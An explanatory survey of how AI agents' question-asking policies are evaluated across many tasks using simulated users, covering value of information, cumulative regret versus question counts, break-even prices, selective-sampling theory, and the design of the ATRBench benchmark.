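# Evaluating how AI agents ask users questions across many tasks, using simulated users

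## What is a policy for asking across tasks, and why do single-task tests miss it?

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a language model, that carries out requests by using tools such as a browser, a calendar or an email account. Some agents serve the same person for months. An agent may book a woman's flights in spring, reorder her printer paper in summer and schedule a project meeting in between. If she writes "get me to Lisbon on Tuesday" without mentioning that she never takes overnight flights, the agent must ask or guess. An agent that asks too little will make bookings she would have refused, but asking too much uses up the time it was supposed to save her. Researchers study this trade-off by running agents through long series of requests from simulated people with preset preferences.

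A *task* is one request that the agent carries out for the user, and a sequence is many tasks for the same user. A *session* is one continuous conversation, usually about one task. *Memory* is whatever the agent carries from one session into later ones, such as a file of notes, a table of preferences, or the text of old conversations. A *simulated user* is a program, often a language model, that stands in for a person and answers the agent's questions. Its answers come from a *hidden profile*, a set of preferences that the evaluator knows but the agent cannot see.

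An *asking policy* is the rule by which an agent decides whether to ask, what to ask and when to act instead. A developer may write the rule out ("ask whenever confidence falls below 80%"), or it may be implicit in a trained model's behavior. An agent with a single task needs to consider only the current request. Over a sequence of tasks, it also has to consider what its memory already holds and what the user may want later, because an answer given today can change decisions weeks from now. The user may also have preferences about being asked. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an assistant act alone on work matters but wants to confirm any message to family.

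### What an answer is worth

The standard way to judge a question is by its *value of information*, which is how much learning the answer is expected to improve a decision. Ronald Howard's 1966 paper "Information Value Theory" sets out the idea with the example of a construction company that is bidding for a contract and could pay to learn the lowest rival bid. The company should pay at most the difference between its expected profit with that information and without it, so it should pay nothing if no answer would change its bid.

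The same calculation applies to an agent choosing between a quiet hotel and a central one. Suppose the right choice is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0.4, and the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the user wants quiet. Booking the quiet hotel at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82. Asking first guarantees the right choice, worth 1, so the answer is worth 0.18. If the question takes time and patience worth 0.15 to the user, the agent should ask. At 90% confidence, booking at once is worth 0.94 and the answer only 0.06, so the agent should book without asking.

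*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on this principle. At each turn, a language model estimates how likely each possible user preference is, proposes a few questions and simulates the answers. For each question, the agent computes the expected value of its best action after the answer, then subtracts the value of its best action now and a fixed penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest positive result, or acts if no result is positive. The calculation includes the stakes of the decision. In two tests, a correct guess in an animal game was worth 1 and a correct medical diagnosis 10, so the same doubt could justify asking at a higher penalty in the diagnosis. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

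But each of those tests ended after one task, so the agent had no chance to reuse what it had learned about the user. In the flight version, the agent saw five of a user's earlier choices, could ask questions, and then predicted which of three new flights the user would prefer.

### Elicitation as a sequence of decisions

*Preference elicitation* is the older name for learning from people what a system needs to know to make decisions for them. Chajewska et al. (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, proposed an algorithm that always asks the question with the highest value of information for the current decision and stops once the expected loss from its recommendation falls below a set threshold. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, objected that a system that evaluates questions one at a time can fail to ask any.

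In his counterexample, a system must pick one of seven options for a user. One is safe and worth about 0.75. Each of the other six is a coin toss between two neighbouring outcomes on a ring of six. The user loves one neighbouring pair of outcomes (about 0.95 each) and dislikes the other four (about 0.05 each), but the system does not know which pair. A single question about one outcome can at best narrow the possibilities to two pairs. The best coin toss is then worth about 0.725, still less than the safe option, so the answer changes no decision and has a value of zero. A second question can identify the pair, and the right coin toss is worth 0.95. A system that looks only one question ahead therefore asks nothing and takes the safe option.

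Boutilier's remedy was to treat elicitation as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard mathematical model for making a series of choices without seeing the full state of the world. The hidden state is the user's preferences. Each question is an action with a penalty, each answer updates the system's probabilities for those preferences, and a final decision ends the process. The system can then value a question partly because it makes later questions worth asking. But the process still covers only one final decision, and the preferences stay fixed throughout. Boutilier named long-term interaction, including preferences that change over time, as a challenge for later work.

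### A question that pays only through reuse

A question can also be worth asking over many tasks even when its penalty exceeds its benefit to any single task. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a seat preference. Asking about it carries a penalty of 0.15, and knowing the answer improves each flight booking by 0.05, so asking loses 0.10 on any single booking. An agent that weighs the question only against the current booking will never ask, even if it waits until the preference is relevant. Yet if the agent asks once and remembers the answer, four bookings gain 4 × 0.05 = 0.20, which is more than the penalty of 0.15.

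An evaluator judges this question differently depending on the test. The table gives the score of an agent that asks minus the score of one that never asks.

| Flight booking | Each task scored alone, nothing remembered | One sequence, answer kept in memory |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Second | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Third | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Fourth | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Total | −0.40 | +0.05 |

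An evaluator who has only the middle column will count the question as a mistake four times, and a developer who tunes an agent on those scores will train it not to ask. Memory alone does not fix this, because even in the right-hand column the booking where the agent asks shows a loss, and the gain comes in later tasks. If the agent asks about the seat preference while booking a hotel, where the answer is of no use, that task shows the full loss of 0.15.

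Single-task scores can also mislead in the other direction, by giving credit to needless repetition. Suppose a question carries a penalty of 0.15 and its answer adds 0.30 to the score on every task. An agent that asks it again at each of four bookings scores 4 × (0.30 − 0.15) = 0.60, while one that asks once and remembers the answer scores 1.20 − 0.15 = 1.05. Testing each task in isolation cannot distinguish these two agents. Li and colleagues study how an assistant can complete every task correctly and still wear its user down with repeated questions and needless confirmations.

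Few benchmarks evaluate initiative beyond the current task. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve earlier benchmarks for personalised or proactive agents. Three do not score initiative at all, and the other nine credit a question or an unprompted action only within the objective in progress. In robotics, *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) finds the same limit in earlier methods for querying human partners. Its objective instead adds the rewards from all tasks in the sequence and subtracts the cost of every request to the human and the robot's own running costs. A robot may then reasonably ask for a lesson whose cost exceeds the reward from the current task, provided enough similar tasks lie ahead.

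In search research, Kaur, Dammu and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Beyond Static Evaluation* that one-off relevance scores cannot show whether an assistant adapts to a person over time. They tried out simulated shoppers who return for a second session. Their agents carried earlier feedback forward but sometimes applied it where it no longer fitted. The +0.05 entries in the table are therefore not guaranteed, because they assume that the agent finds the stored answer and that the answer still applies.

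### What the evaluator has to control

Running an agent through many tasks and adding up the results is not enough. A low total could mean that the agent asked poor questions or that it lost the answers. It could also mean that no later task happened to need them. Wu and colleagues point out that an ordinary record of use mixes these causes together, and that nobody can read from it what a skipped question would have been worth. To separate them, the evaluator has to control four things:

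- what the user wants
- what the agent can already know
- which later tasks depend on the answer
- how the system stores answers

Each synthetic user in ActiveWebPref, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, has a hidden profile of 27 attributes that determines what the user wants. A formula computes the value of any choice from this profile, so no second model has to judge whether the outcome was good. The evaluator can also rerun a task as if the agent had known a preference and measure how much the value changes, even if the agent never asked about that preference.

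Controlling what the agent already knows is hard. If a preference appears in an old conversation, the test measures recall, and if the agent can guess it, a good score shows very little. Li and colleagues had to deal with guessing because they modelled their four simulated users on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*, whom a language model may well recognise. A model that was told who the character was predicted 53.2% of the preference settings correctly. After the researchers replaced names, workplaces and places, it predicted 46.4% correctly, close to the 45.2% expected by chance. Wu and colleagues guard against lucky guesses by keeping only preferences that go against an agent's likely default, so a helpful agent that doesn't know the preference would plausibly do the wrong thing.

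Later tasks need an explicit link to the user's earlier answers. Wu and colleagues tie each of 284 preferences to one later task whose correct outcome depends on it. They run each task several times with a simulated agent that knows the preference and several times with one that doesn't, and they keep the task only if the informed agent usually succeeds and the uninformed one does not. Wang and colleagues add decoys, such as a favourite colour, which sound personal but never affect any task, so asking about them wastes a question.

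Both teams give every agent the same memory, so that differences in score come from the asking. Li and colleagues want to test memory, so they swap memory systems and keep the users, sessions and tools the same. Either design can work, but the results become hard to interpret when each agent brings its own memory and the evaluator attributes the whole difference in score to the agent's questions.

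### Why evaluators simulate the user

Tests with real people meet these requirements poorly. Balog and Zhai (2025), in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, compare simulation with the three usual ways of testing interactive systems. Fixed collections of test data are cheap and repeatable, but they cannot respond to a question nobody foresaw. Studies with recruited participants show real behaviour but are expensive, and a second run rarely reproduces the first because participants tire and learn. Tests on a live service reach many people, but the experimenter has little control over who they are and cannot see what the same person would have done with a different system.

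That last limitation matters most for asking policies, because comparing two policies fairly means giving both the same user, with the same wants and the same tasks in the same order. A simulated user can be reset to the first day, whereas a person who has told one assistant about aisle seats cannot undo that before meeting another. Li and colleagues also run separate tests within a single history. They freeze the state of the simulated world and the agent's memory at chosen points and run short tests on separate copies, 33 for each user, so that no test affects the next.

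The other large advantage of simulated users is that their preferences are known. Few people could list everything they want from an assistant, let alone put a number on each item, but evaluators have this information for a simulated user. Simulated users also make long tests more practical. The timeline in Li and colleagues' benchmark covers 99 sessions over four months for each of four users. They tested four memory systems with four language models, for a total of sixteen pairings and 6,336 sessions. With human participants, each pairing would need its own people for four months.

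With a simulated user, the evaluator has to specify the user's reactions as well as their preferences, as someone did in choosing the 0.15 in the seat example. Wang and colleagues apply a fixed penalty for each question, even when the simulated user refuses to answer, and a further penalty for the privacy risk of each disclosure. They acknowledge that real users may answer vaguely, change their minds or find questions more annoying than these penalties assume. Balog and Zhai note that current language models imitate idealised reasoning better than fatigue or limited memory. They also argue that an imperfect simulator can still be useful, since search engines tend to keep their relative ranking even when the relevance judgments behind a test are incomplete. This argument is weaker for asking policies, because a simulator's errors may affect some policies more than others. For example, a simulated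 user who never tires favours the agent that asks most, unless the penalty per question makes up for it.

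## How is regret weighed against the number of questions?

After running an agent through a sequence of tasks, an evaluator has two totals to compare: the value the agent lost through poor decisions, and the number of questions it put to the user. For a sequence of T tasks, write U(t) for the value of what the agent did on task t, V(t) for the value that a chosen reference policy would get on the same task, and q(t) for the number of questions the agent asked during it. Then:

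- *cumulative regret* is the sum of V(t) − U(t) over tasks 1 to T
- *question count* is the sum of q(t) over tasks 1 to T

If the best hotel is worth 1 to the user and the agent books one worth 0.4, that booking adds 0.6 to its total regret. Total regret and the number of questions are each easy to lower alone, because an agent can get its regret close to zero by asking about everything, or its question count to zero by never asking.

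### Choosing the reference policy

Regret can be measured against what the human would have done. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) measures how much less reward an agent collects than a human mentor who starts from the same situation. The mentor may be imperfect, so regret can be negative. For example, the agent may find a better flight connection that a user booking in a hurry would have missed.

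With a simulated user, the evaluator can let a copy of the agent read the user's hidden profile, so the copy has every preference without asking any questions. Regret measured against this copy includes the loss from every preference the tested agent doesn't know, even those too minor to justify a question.

The evaluator can also penalise the reference agent for asking questions. An *oracle* is a reference agent with information that the tested agent lacks. In ActiveWebPref, Wang and colleagues use an oracle that sees the user's hidden answers and the actual future tasks, then works out which questions to ask, and when, to maximise net utility (task value minus the penalties for questions). It faces the same penalties as any other agent, so it skips questions that would add less task value than their penalty.

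A penalty for each question can change which policy ranks higher. In an invented example with 20 tasks, policy A asks 10 questions and completes tasks worth 17.0 in total, while policy B asks 2 questions and reaches 15.8. The human alone would reach 16.5, and an agent that knew the answers without asking would reach 18.0. With a penalty of 0.20 per question, the oracle asks 4 questions, completes tasks worth 17.6 and scores 16.8 after the penalty, compared with 15.0 for A and 15.4 for B.

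| Reference policy | Total for the reference | Regret of A | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human's own actions | 16.5 | −0.5 | 0.7 |
| Free knowledge of every preference | 18.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Oracle that pays for its questions | 16.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

A beats B by 1.2 in both of the top two rows because changing the reference moves both scores by the same amount. B wins in the bottom row because the evaluator subtracts a penalty for the questions each policy asked. So when all policies face the same tasks, the reference only sets the zero point, and the ranking depends on how the evaluator penalizes questions. Ratios do depend on the reference. A has less than half of B's regret in the middle row, but that comparison makes no sense in the top row.

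The same reversal occurs in ActiveWebPref. Over ten tasks, an agent that asks about every unknown preference completes work worth 7.263 on average, compared with 6.289 for one that never asks. But its regret relative to the oracle that is penalized for questions is 2.147, while the agent that never asks has a regret of 0.769. The oracle knows the future, so no real agent could reach zero regret. Wang and colleagues therefore say they cannot tell how much of their own agent's regret comes from poor forecasts and how much from choosing or timing questions poorly.

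The choice of reference can change how agents rank when an early action changes the later tasks. If an agent cancels a conference registration that the user cannot get back, and the evaluator then compares it with a reference placed in the same situation, the agent may look faultless on the remaining tasks. Plaut and colleagues avoid this by running the mentor separately from the start. In their simplest example, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that picks the wrong action on the first step has a regret of T − 1 under their definition.

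### Minimax regret is a different quantity

In older work on preference elicitation, such as Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier's 2009 paper "Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes", "regret" usually means *minimax regret*, which a system computes before it knows what the user wants. For each option, the system calculates the furthest the option could fall short of the best alternative under any preferences that fit the user's answers so far. It then picks the option whose worst shortfall is smallest.

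In the earlier choice between a quiet hotel and a central one, the right hotel is worth 1 and the wrong one 0.4. A third hotel, fairly quiet and fairly central, is worth 0.8 to either user. The worst shortfall is 0.6 for either of the first two hotels and 0.2 for the third, so the system books the third without needing any probabilities.

Cumulative regret is calculated afterwards, for one user whose preferences the evaluator knows. If that user wanted quiet, booking the quiet hotel has zero regret, whatever its worst case was. The two measures can also lead to different amounts of asking. A system that stops asking once its minimax regret falls below 0.25 will ask nothing here. That is reasonable for one booking, but over 20 such bookings it accumulates a regret of 20 × 0.2 = 4.0, all of which a single question at the start could have prevented.

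### Four ways to combine the two totals

Theorists often keep total regret and total questions separate and ask how fast each one grows. They want both to be *sublinear*, meaning that regret per task and questions per task shrink towards zero as T increases. For example, a total that grows like the square root of T is sublinear. It is about 10 after 100 tasks and about 100 after 10,000. Plaut and colleagues considered combining the totals into one objective but said it was unclear how to choose the trade-off between them. Keeping them separate avoids that choice, but it cannot rank two policies if both totals are sublinear for each policy.

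Policies can be ranked by setting a penalty p per question and computing regret + p × question count for each policy. The policy with the lowest total ranks first. Minimising this total is the same as maximising net utility. The regret term must exclude question penalties. Regret measured against an oracle that is also penalised for its questions already includes them, so adding p × question count would count each question twice.

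A cap limits how much an agent may ask, so agents can be compared on regret alone, without setting how much each question counts against regret. A cap on the whole sequence lets an agent use its entire allowance in the first session, which a cap on each task prevents. Wang and colleagues use a cap that resets with each new task. They also rerun rival methods with each user's total asking cost limited to their own agent's total for that user, so no rival can score higher just by asking more.

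The last approach is to report a frontier. Most asking policies have a setting, such as a confidence threshold, that controls how often they ask. The evaluator runs the policy at many settings and plots regret against the number of questions. A policy is clearly worse than another if it has both higher regret and more questions. Otherwise, the reader can choose a point on the curve. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) includes such a plot for a forecaster that decides when to request the correct answer, over 50,000 rounds of simulated prediction.

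### The break-even price

Policies A and B from the earlier example show how these approaches can give different results. A has a regret of 1.0 with 10 questions, B has 2.2 with 2 questions, and a third policy, C, has 1.8 with 6 questions, all measured against the reference with free knowledge. The last three columns give regret plus the penalty for the questions, so lower is better.

| Policy | Questions | Regret | Price 0.05 | Price 0.15 | Price 0.30 |
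|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| B | 2 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| C | 6 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.6 |

A is better than B when questions are cheap and worse when they are expensive. The ranking flips at the *break-even price*, which is the difference in regret divided by the difference in questions:

(2.2 − 1.0) / (10 − 2) = 0.15

A's eight extra questions save 1.2 in task value, an average of 0.15 per question. If a perfectly completed task is worth ten minutes of the user's time, 0.15 is worth 90 seconds. A is then the better policy for anyone who would rather answer an average question than lose 90 seconds.

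An evaluator who reports the break-even weight per question does not have to defend a particular weight. Readers can apply their own, and they may not need an exact one. If every plausible weight is below the break-even value of 0.10, policy A is better. If plausible weights run from 0.05 to 0.30, the test does not show which policy is better, and a single net score would hide that.

The break-even price is also only as precise as the regret estimates used to calculate it. If the true difference in regret could be anything from 0.8 to 1.6, the break-even price could be anything from 0.10 to 0.20. The price becomes very unstable when two policies ask almost the same number of questions, because the evaluator is then dividing by a number close to zero. In that case it is simpler to compare their regret directly.

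Policy C is on the frontier because neither A nor B has both lower regret and fewer questions. No per-question penalty makes C the best choice, but a cap on questions can. If at most 5 questions are allowed, only B qualifies. With a cap of 6 to 9, C has the lowest regret, and with a cap of 10 or more, A does. A developer who tunes only against a per-question penalty would never choose C, even for a product with a firm limit of six questions.

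All of these methods treat questions as interchangeable unless the evaluator gives them different weights. Ten questions spread over 20 tasks count the same as ten in the first session, and a yes-or-no question counts the same as a request to rank five airlines.

### Counting surprises

In some theoretical work, regret and the number of questions are almost the same number. *Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring what people value from how they act. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) extends it to an agent that performs a series of tasks for the same human. Each task has its own known goal, such as parking a car in a tight space. The agent has to learn the human's standing preferences, which apply to every task, such as not boxing in the neighbours.

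For each task, the agent proposes a way of acting. The human accepts the proposal if its value is within a tolerance ε of the human's best. Otherwise, the human is surprised and demonstrates what the agent should have done. The agent's score is the number of surprises, so each demonstration counts as one mistake. The agent learns from each demonstration but cannot ask before it acts.

The algorithm keeps a region containing every set of preferences that the human might have, and acts as if the centre of the region were correct. Each surprise rules out at least half of the region. The algorithm then draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains, which shrinks the volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d+1))), where d is the number of preferences. Settings very close to the truth always survive, so the volume can't shrink forever. This limits the number of surprises to at most

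2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d / ε)

which is of order d² log(d/ε). The limit does not depend on T. It holds for any order of tasks, including one that an adversary picks to cause as many mistakes as possible.

Amin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better than order d log(1/ε) against such an adversary. In their construction, the adversary goes through the preferences one at a time and sets each task so that either choice is equally likely to be right. Every algorithm then gets about half of the tasks wrong. After a full pass, the adversary starts again with finer distinctions.

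The result is much better if the agent can choose the tasks, because it can then learn all the preferences to within ε from about log(1/ε) demonstrations, however many preferences there are. It designs each task so that one demonstration answers a yes-or-no question about every preference at once, which halves the remaining range for each. Real agents can seldom choose their users' tasks but can choose their questions, which suggests that a question count is of little use unless the evaluator also reports how much each question covers.

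The surprise count leaves out the human's work of checking every proposal. Amin and colleagues argue that the check needs only a yes or no, and that a shortfall nobody notices should arguably not count as a mistake. The second claim is harder to accept for an agent that books travel, because a user may never learn that there was a better flight.

### Selective sampling

*Selective sampling* is the study of learners that make a long series of predictions and decide each time whether to request the correct answer, or *label*. It is close to the problem of asking across tasks, because researchers measure regret and the number of requests separately and try to keep both low. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm with a guarantee on each. In every round, the learner predicts a label for the situation it sees,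 then decides whether to request an expert's answer, which may be wrong. Regret is the number of wrong predictions beyond those that the best possible predictor would have made.

The learner requests a label when its current estimate only slightly favours one answer, relative to how much the models that still fit the earlier labels disagree. If all of those models give the same answer, it does not request one.

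The number of labels the algorithm needs depends on the *eluder dimension*, which measures how many different ways situations can leave the remaining models in disagreement, and on the number of close calls, where even the best predictor is barely more confident in one answer than in another. If confidence differs by at most ε, a wrong prediction adds at most ε to regret, but requesting a label still adds 1 to the label count. The limit on regret therefore includes ε times the number of close calls, while the limit on labels includes the full number. An asking policy driven only by uncertainty has the same weakness, because it may ask many questions about choices the user hardly cares about, where a value-of-information rule would not ask.

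If there are no close calls and the list of candidate models is finite, neither regret nor the number of labels has to grow with the number of rounds, T, apart from logarithmic factors. In harder cases, at least one of them must grow. Sekhari and colleagues construct a family of problems in which any algorithm that requests fewer than √T labels has an expected regret of at least √T on some member of the family. With 10,000 rounds, for example, an algorithm that requests fewer than 100 labels will make an average of at least 100 extra mistakes on some problem in the family.

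The trade-off can be much milder in practice. In simulations from *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, a forecaster that chose which labels to request had only slightly higher regret than one that saw every label, and it used far fewer labels.

In selective sampling, the learner receives the label after it predicts, so the label can help only in later rounds. An assistant normally asks before it acts, so the answer can also improve the current task. The theory therefore covers only a question's value for later tasks, which single-task tests leave out.

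### When mistakes cannot be undone

Most results of this kind assume that the learner can recover from any mistake. Plaut and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model, each time step goes as follows:

1. The agent observes its situation.
2. It decides whether to ask the mentor.
3. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do in that situation.
4. The agent acts, and its action affects which situation comes next.

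The agent never sees its reward, so it learns only from the mentor. It cannot go back to the start, and the number of possible situations may be infinite.

The agent also has to know when it needs help, so Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*, meaning that what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one, and the possible loss grows at most in proportion to the distance between the two. In their example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, describing the situation by size alone would break the assumption, and the agent would need a description that puts the two cases far apart.

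For a personal assistant, finding the right description may be the hardest part. A user may approve an email to her sister but not one with nearly identical wording to a colleague. An agent that measures similarity by wording would treat the colleague's email as familiar and send it without asking.

The algorithm uses an ordinary learner to suggest an action, then finds the nearest earlier situation in which the agent asked and the mentor took that same action. If that situation is too far from the current one, the agent asks the mentor and copies the answer. Otherwise it follows the suggestion. The agent also occasionally asks at random, even in familiar situations, to keep training the learner.

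Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and the number of questions both grow no faster than

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

apart from logarithmic and constant factors, where n is the number of features that describe a situation. The exponent is always below 1, so the agent comes to perform almost as well as the mentor and also asks less and less often. The exponent approaches 1 as n increases, because the agent needs more and more examples to have one near every situation it might meet.

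The guarantee also requires that the mentor act according to a rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn from examples. In an earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that without such a condition, any algorithm whose questions become rare can do arbitrarily badly in the worst case, even when the mentor could avoid disaster with certainty and local generalisation holds.

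### Long-run guarantees in tests of 10 to 30 tasks

Benchmarks for asking questions across tasks are short compared with the horizons in these theorems. ActiveWebPref, for example, has 20 future tasks per user, and the guarantees provide very little information at that length.

With a tolerance of 0.1, the limit from Amin and colleagues allows 14 surprises for one preference, 48 for two, about 1,060 for ten and about 8,000 for 27, the size of an ActiveWebPref profile. A 20-task test cannot contain more than 20 surprises, so the limit is uninformative when there are two or more preferences to learn. The lower bound is more informative. If each of the 20 tasks depends on a preference the agent has never met, and both choices are equally likely to be right, an agent that cannot ask will get about 10 wrong.

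The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues asks in every step with at least a fixed probability, which they set from T and n. This gives a minimum for the expected number of questions:

| Features describing a situation | 10 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 9.5 | 12.8 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 12.1 | 17.0 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 17.5 | 25.7 |

With ten features, the agent asks in at least 17 of 20 steps. This minimum would fall to one question in every ten steps only if the sequence had 10,000 steps with one feature, or 10^22 steps with ten. The comparison is a little harsh, since a step is one action and a task may take many. But even if each of 20 tasks took 30 actions, an agent with ten features would still ask in about three quarters of the 600 steps. Plaut and colleagues say that their limits are barely sublinear when there are many features and that the algorithm is not ready for practical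 use.

Ranking policies by how their regret grows in the long run can also give the wrong order for a short test. Suppose one policy never asks and loses 0.1 on every task, while another learns and has a total regret of √T after T tasks. The first policy's regret is linear, which counts as failure under the theory. But after 20 tasks its regret is 2.0, compared with about 4.5 for the learner, and the two are equal only at task 100. The better policy depends on how long the user will keep the agent.

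An evaluator also cannot reliably detect sublinear growth in such a short test. If regret grows in proportion to T, it doubles between task 10 and task 20. With the exponent for ten features, it grows by a factor of 1.94, and a single unlucky booking could hide the difference. These theorems also assume that the human's way of judging or acting stays fixed. Limits on regret when preferences change usually include an extra term for the amount of change.

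For a benchmark of this length, the totals and the break-even price are more useful than a claim about how the totals grow. The theorems still show what makes the problem hard: many independent preferences, tasks that someone else chooses, choices between nearly equal options, and situations that look alike but call for different actions.

### Cumulative regret in a longer test

A test with hundreds of rounds can show the shape of the regret curve. Gan, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences*, simulated 50 users who each made 500 requests to a personal agent. For each request, the agent had to pick one of 60 *skills* (external tools such as a flight search or a weather service), six in each of ten subject areas. Nine in ten requests did not name a skill, so the right choice depended on the user's hidden habits. The rest named a skill that was not the user's usual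 one. Each wrong pick added 1 to cumulative regret, and the agent learned after every pick whether it had been right.

Two of the agents put the user's record into the language model's prompt and let the model choose. One record listed the user's five most recent successful picks in the subject area, and the other gave the number of successes and attempts for every skill. In another design, a small local program learned the user's habits and made the choice, and the language model only checked whether the request named a skill. One version compared success rates, and the other used a *bandit* algorithm, which also tries skills it has little data on.

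The table gives results with the model Qwen3-30B for users who always want the same skill in each subject area. The last column comes from a separate set of requests after the 500 rounds.

| Agent | Regret after 500 rounds | Average error rate during the run | Error rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with no record | 377.2 | 75% | 76% |
| Recent successes in the prompt | 363.9 | 73% | 73% |
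| Full record in the prompt | 269.5 | 54% | 47% |
| Local success rates | 126.3 | 25% | 18% |
| Local bandit | 135.7 | 27% | 16% |

Gan and colleagues report that regret grew almost linearly for both agents with the record in the prompt. The error rates are consistent with this, since the agent with recent successes was no more accurate at the end than on average during the run, and the one with the full record had improved only a little. Stronger models made better use of the full record, but even with GPT-5.2, the full-record agent's regret was 208.7, compared with 107.2 for local success rates.

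Regret that grows in a straight line is a sign of poor learning only if an agent could match the reference. In a second condition, each user had a mix of favourites, and the simulator drew the wanted skill at random for each request. The reference was still the skill drawn, so even an agent that knew the exact probabilities would keep making mistakes, and its regret would end up growing in a straight line. The condition with fixed habits is therefore the clearer evidence. Gan and colleagues describe the bandit version as having the lowest regret throughout, but their tables show that the version using local success rates had lower regret for fixed habits with all three language models. The bandit version had lower regret for mixed habits, at 264.8 against 295.3 with Qwen3-30B.

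The prompt fell short mostly because the model did not act on the information in it. When Gan and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B the bandit's learned preferences as percentages, it did not choose the top-ranked skill in 87% of the requests that named no skill. A strict instruction to pick the highest percentage reduced this to 69%. The model was roughly three times as accurate when it followed the ranking as when it did not. An agent can thus accumulate regret even with the right answer in memory, and an evaluator who sees only the regret total could easily blame the agent for asking too little.

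The result also depends on requests that give no clue to the right skill. When Gan and colleagues rewrote every request that named no skill to describe the wanted skill's distinctive features, the language model with no record had a regret of 35.7 over 500 rounds, compared with 216.3 for the local bandit. The model's regret fell below the bandit's when somewhere between one third and two thirds of those requests included such a description.

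None of these agents asked questions, so the study measures regret but not the number of questions. The simulated user still had to judge 500 picks, though. Gan and colleagues also tested the agents with feedback in only half of the rounds, chosen at random. For users with mixed habits, the local bandit's regret rose from 262.1 to 305.5. That is 43.4 more wrong picks for about 250 fewer judgements, or about 0.17 wrong picks per judgement avoided. Full feedback is therefore better if a wrong pick bothers the user more than about six times as much as giving a judgement. An agent that chose when to request feedback, as in selective sampling, might achieve the same regret with fewer judgements.

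## Do agents ask now for what they will need later?

The skill-picking agents in the last experiment learned from feedback on each choice and never asked the user anything. ATRBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues released in May 2026, tests agents that can ask. ATR stands for Ask-to-Remember, the decision whether to ask about a preference that the current task does not need but a later one will. Wu and colleagues give the example of a user who avoids crowded or loud events but never mentions it. If the assistant asks about this during an earlier, related task, it will later decline an invitation to a crowded event on the user's behalf; otherwise, it will accept.

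The eight models tested almost never asked questions unless the prompt raised the idea, and even then they mostly asked about the wrong things. It is harder to say how much the agents are at fault, because a good score also requires guessing which of many possible preferences the benchmark contains.

### An episode from start to finish

Each episode follows one simulated user. Wu and colleagues took 20 characters from Nemotron-Personas-USA, Nvidia's collection of synthetic profiles of Americans, and had GPT-5.4 write *standing rules* for each. A standing rule is a lasting preference that settles a recurring decision, such as replying "tentative" when an invitation conflicts with something unresolved. Each rule comes with the answer the user would give if asked about it and the action an informed assistant should later take. The final set has 284 rules, 11 to 19 per user, on travel, reservations,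 shopping, scheduling, documents and messages.

The episode begins with *learning sessions*, in which the user is present and brings everyday requests. There are 568 sessions across all users, two for every rule. The user opens with a vague request, such as help with a dinner reservation, and the agent has to ask for the cuisine, the date and the number of guests. It may also ask about standing preferences. GPT-5.4 plays the user. Its prompt contains a short life story and the details of the current request, but none of the hidden rules.

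After each learning session, a program adds the full transcript, including any search results, to the agent's prompt for the next session, so the agent doesn't have to decide what to save. After the last learning session, the program freezes this record.

The *test sessions* come next, one for each rule. The user is offline, so the agent can't ask anything and has only the new request and the same frozen record in every test. Nothing the agent does in one test carries over to another. A program then compares the agent's action with the one the rule requires.

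Wu and colleagues build each test around tempting wrong choices. In an example from their instructions for writing tests, the user's rule is to stay with the same theme, which is nature, so the right choice is a garden. The wrong choices are a scenic overlook that is also natural but far away, a temple rated 4.8 and a café rated 4.9. An agent that doesn't know the rule will tend to follow the ratings. The request also must not hint at the answer. If the rule is to draft messages for approval before sending them, the request can't contain the word "draft" and might instead be to send someone a quick note.

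GPT-5.4 wrote the learning sessions without seeing the rules, so that the sessions would not reveal them. Wu and colleagues then favoured sessions that use the same tools as the tests. For 205 of the 284 rules, at least one learning session involves the kind of action that the rule governs. The other 79 govern actions that no learning session involves, so the agent has no natural reason to bring them up earlier.

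### How the simulated user answers

The simulated user can't reveal a rule that it has never seen, so the answers have to come from somewhere else. Each message from the agent goes through these steps:

1. The agent writes its message and, in a separate field that the user never sees, its reason for sending it.
2. A model called the Router (Gemini 3 Flash Preview) reads both and decides whether the message asks about a preference, habit or default that would matter in future tasks. If it does, the Router copies out the question.
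3. A second model, the Classifier (GPT-5.4), compares that question with the user's hidden rules and picks one rule or none. A rule matches only if it covers the situation in the question and directly answers what the question asks.
4. A program tells the simulated user to put a placeholder in its reply where the answer would go.
5. The program replaces the placeholder with the rule's answer if there was a match. Otherwise it inserts a stock phrase that begins "no strong preference there".

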